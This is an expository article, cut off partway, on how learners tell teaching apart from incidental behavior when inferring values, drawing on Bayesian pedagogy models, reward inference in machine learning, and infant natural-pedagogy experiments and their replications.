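# Telling instructive human behavior apart from incidental behavior when inferring values from data

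## Why the purpose of an act matters to a learner

Many machine-learning systems estimate what people want from records of what they did, such as a route, a click, a rating or a page of text. A person's reason for producing a piece of behavior or text is its purpose. Behavior is instructive when the person chose it so that an observer would learn something from it, as a parent does when showing a child how to tie a shoe. It is incidental when the person had some other reason, though an observer may still learn from it. Developmental psychologists, roboticists and people who train language models have each asked, in different forms, whether a learner should treat the same act differently depending on its purpose, and how the learner could find out what that purpose was.

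*Learning from Others* (Shafto, Goodman and Frank, 2012) illustrates why purpose matters with a search for coffee. A resident of Paris who wants to find the city's best cup wanders far from home and sees three people buy coffee, each in a different café. The first, a tourist, buys a cup and looks down at it. Véronique, who lives in the resident's neighborhood, does the same. Madeleine, also a neighbor, buys a cup, sees the resident watching and nods at it. The purchases look nearly alike, but Madeleine's café seems the most likely to have the best coffee, followed by Véronique's and then the tourist's. The tourist probably chose a café at random. Véronique may have come this far for the coffee, or she may have been short of time. Madeleine could have terrible taste, but her nod is an ostensive signal (a cue that marks a message as intended for the receiver), and it leaves little doubt that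 she came for the coffee.

### Random, goal-directed and communicative acts

Shafto and colleagues put this intuition into Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a learner should hold after seeing some evidence:

P(h | a, e, g) ∝ P(h) × P(a | g, h) × P(e | a, h)

Here h is a hypothesis about the world, a the act, e its effect and g the actor's goal. P(h) is the learner's prior belief in h. The other two terms are likelihoods, the probabilities of what the learner observed if the hypothesis were true. To compare two hypotheses, the learner divides the likelihood under one by the likelihood under the other. If an act is eight times as probable under one hypothesis, the odds in favor of that hypothesis rise eightfold. If it is equally probable under both, the learner learns nothing from it. The three coffee drinkers differ in P(a | g, h), the only term that depends on the actor's psychology. Shafto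 and colleagues point out that most models of learning omit this term and treat the evidence as a random collection of facts.

In one example, Bob presses buttons A and B on a box at the same time, and a light comes on. The cause might be A alone, B alone, or both together.

- If Bob pressed buttons at random, each of these explanations keeps a probability of one third.
- If Bob knows the box and just wants light, "it needs both" rises to one half. When both buttons are necessary he has to press both, whereas if A were enough he would press A alone half the time.
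- If Bob is teaching, "it needs both" rises to two thirds after one step of reasoning. A teacher who knew that A was enough would tend to press only A, because pressing both would confuse the pupil. When teacher and pupil go on reasoning about each other, the probability climbs to one.

An earlier experiment by Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum supports part of this. Adults who watched a knowledgeable person press both buttons to turn on the light concluded that it needed both. Those who watched an ignorant person do the same stayed unsure, even though the physical evidence was identical. But the strongest inference is safe only when the actor is teaching, and people are not teaching in most of what they do in front of one another.

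### From facts to values

The coffee hunter knows roughly what the customers want and is trying to learn a fact about the world, whereas a machine that infers values usually starts with a model of how the world works and has to learn what the person wants. Researchers usually represent values as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action, or course of action according to how much the person wants it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, assuming that the behavior roughly maximizes it. The behavior is often a demonstration, which is a recorded sequence of a person's actions.

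"Roughly" needs a definition, and nearly everyone uses the same one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it this way for a person who picks one option from a set:

P(choice | r) = exp(β × r(choice)) / Σ exp(β × r(option))

The sum runs over every option the person had. This model is called the noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, actor. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward, and β sets how reliably the person chooses the better options. If two options' rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and about 95% at β = 3. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes this as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers,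 also uses it.

The model has faults even when the person's purpose is clear. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of someone choosing between equally good paths. With one path to the left and one to the right, the model predicts a left turn half the time. With three paths to the right, it predicts a left turn a quarter of the time, although nothing about the person has changed. A learner that miscounts the alternatives will therefore misjudge how much a choice reveals.

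The purpose of an act matters because the learner assumes that the actor is pursuing reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) explicitly assumes that the expert tries to maximize total reward, does not explore by trying random actions, and follows a fixed policy. A person who is still learning the task breaks at least one of these conditions.

Jeon and colleagues distinguish information about what people want that is "purposefully communicated" from information that people reveal unintentionally. A person who switches a robot off in a panic reveals a good deal about her wishes without meaning to teach it anything, and so does a person who lines up shoes by the door. The same exponential formula covers both cases, provided the learner correctly identifies the options the person was choosing between. Suppose a robot hears "Do not go into the water". Standing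 still would satisfy the instruction, but the speaker was choosing among sentences, and one who wanted the robot to stand still would have picked a different sentence. A model can therefore capture part of what we would call purpose by describing the person's options more accurately.

### Exploring, erring, joking, playing a part

Some behavior resists even this treatment, because the person was not choosing the best option for the goal that the learner has in mind.

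Some demonstrations include exploration. Someone new to a robot arm may swing it through its whole range before starting the task, to see what it does. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational will treat the swing as part of the task, and may conclude that the person prefers wide detours.

Human ratings contain many errors. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use the Linda problem in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. The problem describes Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it can't be more likely because it describes a subset of bank tellers. If a rater makes this mistake while comparing two chatbot answers, the recorded choice looks exactly like a preference.

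Jokes are common in web text. In 2020 the journalist Ben Black published an April Fools' story that the Welsh town of Cwmbran held the world record for roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked it as a prank the same afternoon, but a larger news site had copied it by the next day, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*. Five years later Google's AI tool was presenting the record as fact. Google's *AI Overviews* (2024) describes similar trouble with satire and with sarcastic forum posts, including advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. The AI misread search results in these cases, so they are not evidence about what training does to a model, but they show how easily a joke can lose the context that marks it as one.

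Chat logs can include role-play. For example, a user improvising a crime story with a chatbot may ask, in a burglar's voice, when the family next door goes to bed. The user is voicing the burglar's goal in order to create a good story.

### Reading an act differently, or trusting it less

A learner that suspects one of these purposes can respond in two ways, and they are easy to run together.

A learner that knows the purpose of an act can reinterpret the act by replacing the likelihood with one that fits that purpose. The new likelihood may make the act stronger evidence, as with Madeleine's nod, or weaker evidence, as with the tourist's purchase. It may even make the act evidence for the opposite conclusion. A reporter on an ordinary day writes that Cwmbran holds a record mostly when it does, but a prankster on April 1 writes it only when it does not, because a true story would not be a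 prank. A reader who knows that Black's article was a prank should therefore count it as evidence *against* the record.

The learner can instead down-weight the act, keeping the ordinary reading but letting it move beliefs less. Horter and colleagues do this for ratings. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias produced a given choice, and a higher estimate means a lower β for that comparison. Suppose two answers differ in reward by 2, and the learner must infer which one the rater really prefers. At β = 1, the recorded choice is about 7.4 times as probable if the rater prefers the chosen answer as if she prefers the other. At β = 0.1, it is only 1.2 times as probable. The estimate applies to the choice rather than the question, so a statistician's correct answer to the Linda problem keeps full weight.

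In the experiments, the simulated raters chose the biased answer three times out of four, but models trained with the adjusted β still picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. That is encouraging for a crude detector. However, its judgments were backwards on some kinds of bias, and the experimenters used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find and flip them.

A weight between zero and one cannot turn evidence for a claim into evidence against it, so a learner that only down-weights will at best ignore Black's article. Still, down-weighting is more than a rule of thumb, because it follows from reinterpretation whenever the learner is unsure which interpretation is right.

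### What doubt about purpose does to the evidence

Let p be the probability that the person is teaching. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

P(act | values) = p × P(act | values, teaching) + (1 − p) × P(act | incidental)

Suppose a household robot sees someone set her shoes by the door. Under hypothesis A, she wants shoes kept off the carpet, and under hypothesis B, she does not care. If she wanted to teach the robot her wishes, she would do this with probability 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B. If she were thinking about something else, the probability would be 0.3 under both hypotheses.

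| Probability of teaching (p) | P(act) under A | P(act) under B | Likelihood ratio | Belief in A, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.75 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 56% |

The robot needs no separate rule to discount the act, because the incidental term adds the same amount to both columns, which pulls the ratio toward 1. In this example, the result is close to counting the act as a fraction p of a lesson. Raising 8 to the power 0.49 gives about 2.75, and raising it to the power 0.11 gives about 1.25.

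That match is a coincidence of the numbers. If people hardly ever did the act without meaning to teach, with an incidental probability of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the ratio at p = 0.5 would be 7.4, almost as high as for an act known to be a lesson. The right discount depends on both how much teaching goes on and how often the act happens for other reasons, so one fixed weight for everything from a given source will be wrong for some of it.

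Repetition also helps. At p = 0.1, three such acts by three unrelated people give a combined ratio of about 2. If one person does all three with the same purpose, the ratio is about 3.1, because repeating the act is itself a sign that she is teaching.

The formula also makes a strong simplification by treating incidental behavior as uninformative about values. Véronique's choice of café gave some information about her values even though she was not teaching anybody. If people who are not teaching set their shoes by the door with probability 0.4 under A and 0.2 under B, the ratio never falls below 2, however small p becomes. A learner that treats all incidental behavior as noise discards this information, and the data contain far more incidental behavior than teaching.

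Psychologists have used this kind of mixture to describe people. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, studied how far people generalize from a few examples of a category. If someone chose the examples from the category on purpose, each one that fits a narrow category strengthens the case for it over a broader one. If the examples came from anywhere, they don't favor either category as long as both fit. The paper gave the first assumption a weight of θ and the second a weight of 1 − θ. In two experiments, most people generalized as if they believed some blend of the two, but θ varied widely between people. People giving demonstrations also seem to mix purposes. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found that an even blend of teaching and plain goal pursuit predicted people's demonstrations far better than either model alone.

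### Every token is a target

Ordinary language-model training has no counterpart to p. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for a document is the sum of −log P(token | earlier tokens) over all its tokens, including the first, which the model predicts from a start-of-document marker, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. The same formula applies to a safety manual, a prank and a villain's threat. *Rho-1* (2024) attributes this uniform treatment to earlier methods and instead uses a second model to score tokens, training only on those with high scores. But the scores measure how well a token fits the text the designers want the model to master, not why somebody wrote it.

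A model can learn to distinguish acts by their purpose even when the distinction is not explicit. Knowing that a passage is a joke helps predict the next line, and *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that next-word prediction can therefore lead a model to infer the beliefs and goals of the text's probable author. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) supports this, reporting that six models from four families represent what the sender of a message was trying to do, from pretraining on and even when the sender never states the aim. But the models act on this representation less reliably. When people shared something in the hope of recognition, the default reply respected that only about 65% of the time and otherwise gave unrequested feedback.

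## How children recognize that they are being taught

A baby sees adults cook, argue, tidy up and occasionally show it something, and it has to work out which of these acts are lessons before it understands many words. The best-known account of how infants do this is natural pedagogy. Csibra and Gergely (2009) propose in *Natural pedagogy* that human communication evolved to pass on general knowledge, and that infants come prepared to receive it.

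The theory addresses a weakness of learning by watching. Much cultural knowledge is opaque, meaning that an observer can't see why people do things that way. *Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely, 2013) gives the example of eating with a fork, which is harder than eating by hand. Children who copied only what worked best would never start using a fork, but if they copied everything, they would also pick up every fidget and mistake. Csibra and Gergely suspect that the problem became serious when early humans began making tools to make other tools, because an onlooker could no longer see what many of the steps were for. An expert could get around this by showing the novice which parts mattered.

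Teaching also lets children learn general facts without collecting many examples. Someone who points at two aeroplanes and says "aeroplanes fly" tells the child something about all aeroplanes, and someone who demonstrates how to open one milk carton shows the child how to open that kind of carton. Csibra and Gergely state that this shortcut depends on the communicator being cooperative and well-meaning.

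### Three claims about infants

According to the theory, infants notice ostensive signals, expect them to refer to something, and take what follows as general knowledge.

There is evidence that children notice these signals from birth. Newborns look longer at a face that is looking at them than at one looking away, though not if the face is upside down. They also prefer the high, sing-song speech that adults use with babies, even when their parents were born deaf. Under the theory, a prompt response is also a signal, as when a mother waits for her baby to stop babbling and then answers.

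Senju and Csibra tested whether infants expect a signal to refer to something by showing six-month-olds an adult who turned to look at one of two objects. The infants tended to look at the same object only if the adult had first made eye contact or spoken to them in a sing-song voice. In another study, a woman greeted eight-month-olds and then looked behind one of two barriers. When the barriers came away, the infants' gaze suggested that they had expected to find an object where she had looked.

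The claim about general knowledge bears most directly on values. Suppose an adult smiles at one toy and grimaces at another. She may just like the first toy, or it may be a better toy that other people will like too. Csibra and Gergely report that 18-month-olds who only watched such reactions treated them as one person's taste. When the adult addressed them first, they used her reactions to predict what other people would like. Addressing the children therefore changed whose preferences the smile was evidence about, not just how strong the evidence was. The result is preliminary, because Csibra and Gergely were citing a conference poster.

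Olivier Morin and Marion Vorms objected that much communication isn't general. An infant who generalized everything might hear that the keys are on the table and conclude that tables are where keys belong. In *György Gergely replies to Marion Vorms and Olivier Morin*, Gergely agrees that this would be dangerous, but answers that generality is only a default, which further words or the context can override. That makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because a child who fails to generalize may have noticed something that limited the message to a particular case.

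### The lamp and the blanket

The theory's most famous evidence comes from a lamp experiment. In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light-box by touching it with his forehead. A week later about two-thirds of the infants did the same, even though using a hand is easier. No infant in a control group tried it.

In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király had infants watch an adult light a lamp by touching it with her head. The adult first pretended to be cold and put a blanket around her shoulders. For some infants she held it closed with both hands, and for others she let it hang and rested her free hands on the table. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants copied the head touch, compared with 21% when her hands were occupied. The researchers concluded that infants copy an unusual method only when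 it seems to be the most rational one available.

Two of those researchers later criticized this explanation in their paper with Csibra. Infants counted as rational whether they copied the head touch or ignored it, so no result could have refuted the idea. Király and colleagues instead explained the results by the ostensive signals, since the adult had always spoken to the infant before the demonstration. An infant who expects a lesson has nothing to learn from the head touch if the adult's hands are busy, because the adult used her head only for lack of a free hand. If her hands are free, using the head is probably part of the lesson.

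If this explanation is right, the difference should disappear when the adult ignores the infant. Gergely and Csibra found that it did in an early test, which Jacob describes in *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)*. Király and colleagues then ran a full experiment with 69 infants in four groups. In the communicative setting, the adult sat across a table, called the infant by name, and made eye contact between head touches. In the incidental setting, the infant was playing on the floor with a parent about two meters away. The adult walked in without a greeting, rang a buzzer, and lit the lamp with her head once a hidden light signaled that the infant was watching.

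The infants got the lamp ten minutes later. Those in the communicative setting copied the head touch more often if the adult's hands had been free (p = 0.018), but in the incidental setting, whether her hands had been free made no reliable difference (p = 0.489). Infants who copied had watched for 34.4 seconds on average and those who didn't had watched for 34.1, so attention doesn't obviously explain the results. In a second experiment, infants came back after a week, and whether the adult was in the room made no reliable difference to how many copied her, which counts against the idea that they did it to please her.

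Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, is unconvinced because the infants in the incidental setting were farther away and had to move from the floor to the table for the test, and a change of setting is known to make infants imitate less. Heyes also doubts how much any of the infants learned. Only three of the 28 who copied touched the lamp with their foreheads, while others used a mouth, nose or cheek or just leaned close. Király and colleagues infer that the infants had learned the goal of touching the lamp with the head, but Heyes suggests that watching a head move may prompt an infant to move its own head, while the light draws the infant toward the lamp.

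The difference between free and occupied hands has proved unreliable. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children in a laboratory, at home or at day care. About half of the children in the laboratory and 42% of the others copied the head touch, against 5% at baseline, but whether the adult's hands were visible or covered made no significant difference. The samples were small (only ten children in the laboratory saw free hands), and the adults gave no reason for putting on the blanket, so the result weakens the original finding but does not overturn it.

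Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, reproduced the difference, with 71% of infants copying when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. In a third group, the adult was already wrapped in the blanket during five minutes of play beforehand. Her hands were just as occupied, yet 73% of these infants copied her. Beisert and colleagues conclude that an adult suddenly wrapping herself in a blanket distracts infants, and that infants in the original study had missed the head touch. They also tried to produce the opposite effect by placing red smiley faces beside the adult's free hands. The result was inconclusive, since 53% copied, which did not differ reliably from either original group.

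Király and colleagues reply that the blanket was equally distracting in their incidental setting, where it made no difference. That argument holds only if enough infants in that setting copied the head touch for a difference to show. Beisert and colleagues did not test the role of ostensive signals, because their adult called every infant by name and said "Look what I am doing!" Their result challenges the idea that infants reason about the adult's hands, but it doesn't settle whether infants learn differently when someone addresses them.

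### Mistaking a game for a lesson

A hiding game provides better evidence that being addressed changes what infants learn. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in container A, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in container B in full view, but many infants about a year old still search in A. Jean Piaget made this mistake famous, and psychologists have usually attributed it to a failure to suppress the habit of searching in A. Topál and colleagues suspected that the infants had taken the game as a lesson that such toys belong in A.

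Jacob recounts an experiment that tested ten-month-olds in three ways. When the adult made eye contact, smiled and spoke to the infants, 86% searched in the wrong place. When the adult turned away and ignored them, 43% did, and when a curtain hid the adult completely, 36% did. The signals roughly doubled the error rate. More than a third of the infants still made the mistake without signals, so habit or memory must explain part of the error.

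A second line of evidence has held up less well. In 2008 Yoon, Johnson and Csibra showed nine-month-olds videos of a woman with an unfamiliar object. She either greeted the infant and pointed at the object, or ignored the infant and reached for it. Screens then hid the object, and when they opened, it had sometimes moved or been replaced by a different object. Infants looked longer at a replaced object after the greeting and at a moved object after the reach. Yoon and colleagues concluded that infants remember what an object is when they think someone is teaching them, and otherwise remember where it is.

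Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues (2019), in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, tried twice to reproduce this, registering their plans in advance. In the first attempt, infants' first looks were longer when the object had changed, whether or not the woman had greeted them. Csibra then suggested changes to the method, and the second attempt found no effect on memory. Its data were about four times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. The researchers tested 121 infants but could use only 48 in the main analysis, mostly because babies fussed or looked away, so they could have missed a small effect. Three other experiments, one with infants and two with adults, found a weaker effect, in which participants remembered both the object and its place when nobody addressed them but lost track of the place when somebody did.

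### Deliberate, accidental and needless acts

Older children can show more clearly what they have concluded. A Stanford dissertation, *Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference*, reports six experiments with 312 preschoolers who saw the same evidence about what a new object could do. An adult produced the effect by accident, deliberately, or as a demonstration for the child. This strongly influenced whether the children expected other objects of the same kind to work the same way. Butler and Tomasello (2016), in *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization*, give the example of an object called a "doffel". By the age of four, a child who sees an adult demonstrate that one doffel is magnetic will readily infer that doffels in general are magnetic. Bonawitz and colleagues found that a demonstration can also mislead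 children, who may take the one function they are shown to be the only one.

Children don't need a demonstration to draw general conclusions. According to *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* (Butler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015), children sometimes treat almost any confident, intentional action with a new object as the way people are supposed to use it. Teaching signals make that conclusion stronger or weaker. This suggests that children don't always keep instructive and incidental behavior apart, because an adult who is just doing a task can look confident too.

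Children go further in over-imitation, where they copy steps that plainly do nothing. Lyons and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds an adult getting a toy out of a puzzle box. The adult opened the latches but also tapped the box with a wand, and the children copied the tapping even though they could apparently tell which steps were necessary. In an experiment by Kenward, preschoolers copied actions they had already found to be unnecessary. Király and colleagues explain over-imitation as an extension of natural pedagogy, in which the child takes the needless step to be a social rule, like using a fork.

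Heyes suggests instead that over-imitation may be a habit that adults have rewarded. In experiments from the 1960s onward, researchers praised children for copying some of an adult's actions but not others, and the children soon copied more of both the praised and the unpraised actions. Infants, however, do not always copy needless acts. In one study, 18-month-olds who had already found that they could light the lamp by hand did not copy an adult who lit it with her head, even though her hands were free and she had addressed them. Preschoolers who treat a needless act as a social rule may therefore be using an idea that infants lack.

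### Signs of teaching, or ways of getting attention

Heyes's wider objection is that infants may respond to the signals without understanding them as signs of teaching. She examines five parts of the theory: eye contact, prompt responses, infant-directed speech, gaze following and selective copying. For each she asks whether the effect is real, whether it is inborn, and whether it evolved specifically for teaching. She accepts that infants respond to the first four, but finds that none of the five passes all three tests.

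Infant-directed speech differs from emotional speech between adults mainly in its higher pitch. Babies may prefer it partly because they hear high frequencies better. Animal trainers use similar sounds with dogs and horses. Black iguanas, mouse lemurs and chickens all react to whether another animal is looking at them. Bobwhite chicks are more likely to approach a mother's call if they have heard it in response to their own cries. Heyes concludes that these sensitivities probably evolved for bonding or for social learning in general.

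Csibra and Gergely respond to the evidence from animals in *Natural pedagogy as evolutionary adaptation* (2011), where they write that they know of no other species that learns socially through communication. Meerkats teach their pups by bringing them dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, but they don't tell the pups anything about scorpions. The reply is somewhat convincing, since a chick that likes an answering call isn't learning a general fact from it. Dogs are harder to account for, because they too follow a person's gaze more readily after ostensive signals. Heyes thinks that both dogs and infants could learn to do this, since looking where someone looks is more likely to be rewarding if that person has just made eye contact. If she is right, the skill needs only ordinary learning from rewards and many encounters in which the signal predicts something worth seeing, which would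 make it easier to build into a machine.

Recent studies of gaze and eye contact support parts of both accounts. *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues* (2025) reviews experiments in which seven- and nine-month-olds remembered an object better if an adult had made eye contact before looking at it. Eye contact without the look toward the object had no such effect, as natural pedagogy would predict. But *Ten-month-old infants’ neural tracking of naturalistic speech* (2023) found that infants' brains tracked speech no better when the speaker looked at them.

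Other researchers have replaced the signal with something that only attracts attention. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which an adult shivered before looking at a toy. Infants still followed the adult's gaze, though a shiver isn't addressed to anybody. *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts* (2022) argues that the signals work by arousing the infant. On these accounts, eye contact helps babies learn simply by getting their attention.

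The best cross-cultural test supports Csibra and Gergely's account. The same 2022 review describes infants on a rural island in Vanuatu, where adults and babies spend less time face to face than in Western countries. These infants also followed gaze more readily after communicative signals, so the effect doesn't depend on a Western upbringing. They could still have learned this response from the face-to-face contact they do have.

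Anthropologists have also objected that adults in many small-scale societies hardly teach at all. Csibra and Gergely reply that these anthropologists are looking for Western schooling, with its long verbal explanations. They cite a book on the Kpelle of Liberia. Its author writes that parents don't teach directly, but also describes demonstrations, training and apprenticeships, and quotes parents who say they will teach their children their work. If a brief demonstration counts as teaching, teaching looks universal, but the theory has less to explain, because a brief demonstration may need no special signal.

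### What the signals are worth

Infants' responses to eye contact and sing-song speech are well established, but adults also use both to greet, soothe and play, so these cues are weaker evidence of teaching. Suppose that 10% of an adult's actions in front of a baby are lessons, and that the adult makes eye contact before 90% of lessons and 30% of other actions. Eye contact then raises the probability that the next action is a lesson from 10% to 25%.

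*InCHORRRuS*, a 2025 paper on how adults communicate with infants, notes that eye contact, calling the baby's name and using a sing-song voice usually occur together, so seeing all three may not tell a learner much more than eye contact alone. If the three signals were equally informative and independent, together they would raise the probability to 75%. If they always occurred together, the probability would stay at 25%, and a learner that counted each signal separately would be far too confident.

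The signals are also easy to fake. In the videos that Silverstein and colleagues used, an actress waved and said "Hey baby!" to a camera. *Meaning as mentalization* (2024) describes ostensive signals as working rather like a code that establishes trust without the infant having to work out what the other person is thinking. Heyes likewise considers blind trust one of the theory's real insights, because a child who demanded reasons would never learn customs whose purpose isn't apparent. This trust is fairly safe for babies because most of the people who address them wish them well, but a machine that learns from strangers' text lacks that protection.

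Most of the signals are also lost in writing. Text doesn't record gaze or tone of voice, and an advertisement or a scam can begin with the reader's name or the word "you" just as a lesson can. Chat logs do show when someone replied quickly, but a quick reply can be a joke as well as an explanation.

Children also use what they already know to infer what an adult is teaching them. Toddlers who see a toy mouse hop across a table into a house usually just put the mouse in the house. If the adult says beforehand that the mouse lives there, they copy the hopping more often, because they already know where the mouse is going and the hopping is the new information. A transcript can support the same reasoning because it records what a speaker has already said. It is less likely to record the constraints on what the speaker could do. If a log of the lamp experiment included the head touch but left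 out the blanket, a reader couldn't tell whether the head touch was chosen or forced.

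## The Bayesian model of teaching

A learner that recognizes it is being taught still has to work out what the lesson is. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) model a teacher who chooses examples by considering what the learner will conclude from them, and a learner who draws conclusions by considering why the teacher chose them.

### The two equations

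The teacher knows the correct hypothesis h and chooses some data d to show. The learner sees d and infers h:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the Bayesian model of teaching, a teacher prefers examples that leave the learner believing the truth. The learner updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the teacher would choose those examples if it were true.

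The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most helpful examples. Shafto and colleagues work through a game in which the teacher has a segment of a line in mind and shows the learner two points, each marked as inside or outside the segment. In one case, three pairs of points fit the segment. Two of these pairs each fit one other segment as well, so after seeing either one, a learner expecting random examples would give the right answer a probability of one half. The third pair fits no other segment, so the learner would be certain.

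- At α = 0, the teacher ignores helpfulness and shows each pair a third of the time.
- At α = 1, the teacher chooses in proportion to the belief each pair produces. The decisive pair comes up half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each.
- As α goes to infinity, the teacher shows only the decisive pair.

At an intermediate value, α = 2, the teacher shows the decisive pair two thirds of the time. The single best example is only best if the teacher knows exactly what the learner believes, so a teacher who may be slightly wrong about that is safer spreading choices over several good examples. The 2014 paper uses α = 1 throughout.

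Because each equation depends on the other, the usual solution is to start with a guess about how the data would arise if nobody were teaching, and work out what a learner would conclude from them. The next step is to calculate the choices of a teacher who expects such a learner, then the conclusions of a learner who expects such a teacher, and so on until the numbers reach a fixed point, where they stop changing. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's choices and conclusions resemble the result, not that people go through these steps in their heads.

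The starting guess matters because the equations can have many solutions. Suppose a teacher can show a red or a green card to convey one of two equally likely rules, and nothing about the cards favors either rule. At α = 1, red could stand for the first rule 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and as long as green stands for the other rule equally often, teacher and learner have no reason to change. The equations don't determine which convention to use, so the teacher and learner need some common ground to start from.

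Shafto and colleagues interpret natural pedagogy, the theory that infants expect what they are taught to apply generally, as a claim about the prior P(h): being taught makes general hypotheses more plausible before the learner has seen any evidence. Their equations instead describe how teaching affects the likelihood. Both effects could occur in the same lesson.

### Bob's Box, step by step

Bob presses buttons A and B together and a light comes on. If he presses buttons at random, the probability that both are needed is 1/3. If he knows how the box works and just wants light, that probability is 1/2, leaving 1/4 each for "A alone" and "B alone".

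Now suppose Bob is teaching, and expects the learner to think he just wants light. If A is enough, he can turn on the light with A alone or with both buttons. Pressing A alone would make the learner certain of the truth, whereas after seeing him press both, the learner would give the truth a probability of only 1/4. At α = 1, Bob presses both with probability (1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 1/5. The same is true if B is enough. When the light needs both buttons, he always presses both. A learner who knows all this and sees him press both will believe "both needed" with probability 1 / (1 + 1/5 + 1/5) = 5/7.

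Bob can then take this more sophisticated learner into account. If he pressed both, the learner would now assign "A alone" a probability of only 1/7, so Bob would press both even less often when A is enough.

| Rounds of teaching reasoning | Chance that Bob presses both when A is enough | Belief in "both needed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (he just wants light) | 1/2 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 1 | 1/5 | 5/7 (71%) |
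| 2 | 1/8 | 4/5 (80%) |
| 3 | 1/11 | 11/13 (85%) |
| 10 | 1/32 | 16/17 (94%) |

Each round adds three to the denominator in the middle column, so belief in "both needed" slowly approaches 1. In *Learning from Others*, Shafto and colleagues get 2/3 after one round instead of 5/7 because they start from a Bob who presses at random.

The learner's belief depends heavily on α. At α = 2, it reaches 17/19, or 89%, after a single round. At α = 0, it stays at 1/2 forever, because Bob's choices are no more helpful than before. At α = 1/2, it levels off at about 62% no matter how many rounds follow. So even a learner who is sure that Bob is teaching should not always be sure of the lesson, because that also depends on how carefully Bob chooses.

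### What a teacher leaves out

A learner can also infer things from what the teacher doesn't show. In an example that Shafto and colleagues call Tim's Toy, Tim picks up a complicated toy, pulls a knob that makes it squeak, and stops. The learner initially considers it equally likely that the toy has zero, one or two functions, and the squeak rules out zero.

If Tim pulled the knob at random, the toy is still equally likely to have one function or two. The same is true if Tim simply loves the squeak, because he would have no reason to demonstrate anything else.

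If Tim is teaching, showing only one function is evidence that the toy has only one. A learner shown nothing would have a belief of 1/3 in the truth, whatever it was. Showing one function would raise that belief to 1/2, and showing two would raise it to 1. The teacher chooses among the possible demonstrations in proportion to these beliefs. A teacher whose toy has one function can do nothing or show it, and shows it with probability (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.6. A teacher whose toy has two functions can also show both, so the chance of showing just one is (1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or about 0.27. The learner's belief that the toy has only one function therefore rises from 50% to 69% after one round of reasoning, and it approaches 100% with more rounds.

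Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this prediction on 85 preschoolers at a science museum. They built a toy out of colored pipes with four hidden functions. Pulling out a yellow tube made it squeak, and it also had a light, a pad that played music, and a mirror that reversed the child's face. The experiment had four conditions:

- **Taught:** the adult said that she would show the child how her toy worked, and made it squeak twice.
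- **Interrupted:** she gave the same lesson, then said that she had to go and write something down.
- **Accident:** she said that she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, and did it again.
- **Baseline:** she only showed the child the toy.

She then invited every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

| Condition | Children | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Playtime spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
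|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 25 | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 20 | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 20 | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 20 | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

On every measure, the taught children explored reliably less than the other three groups combined. Their shorter playtime doesn't explain this, because they also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute. The most interesting comparison is with the interrupted lesson, where children heard the same words and saw the same squeaks but had a reason to think the adult might have shown them more. However, the main test combined the other three groups, so it is weaker evidence about this particular comparison.

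A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether the adult had to address the child. Some children received the lesson directly. Others watched from about two meters away while the adult taught another child or their own parent. In a fourth group, the adult said to herself that she liked making her toy squeak. Children taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions. The average was 0.75 for those who overheard a lesson for another child, 1.31 for those who overheard a lesson for their parent, and 1.00 for those who saw the adult amuse herself.

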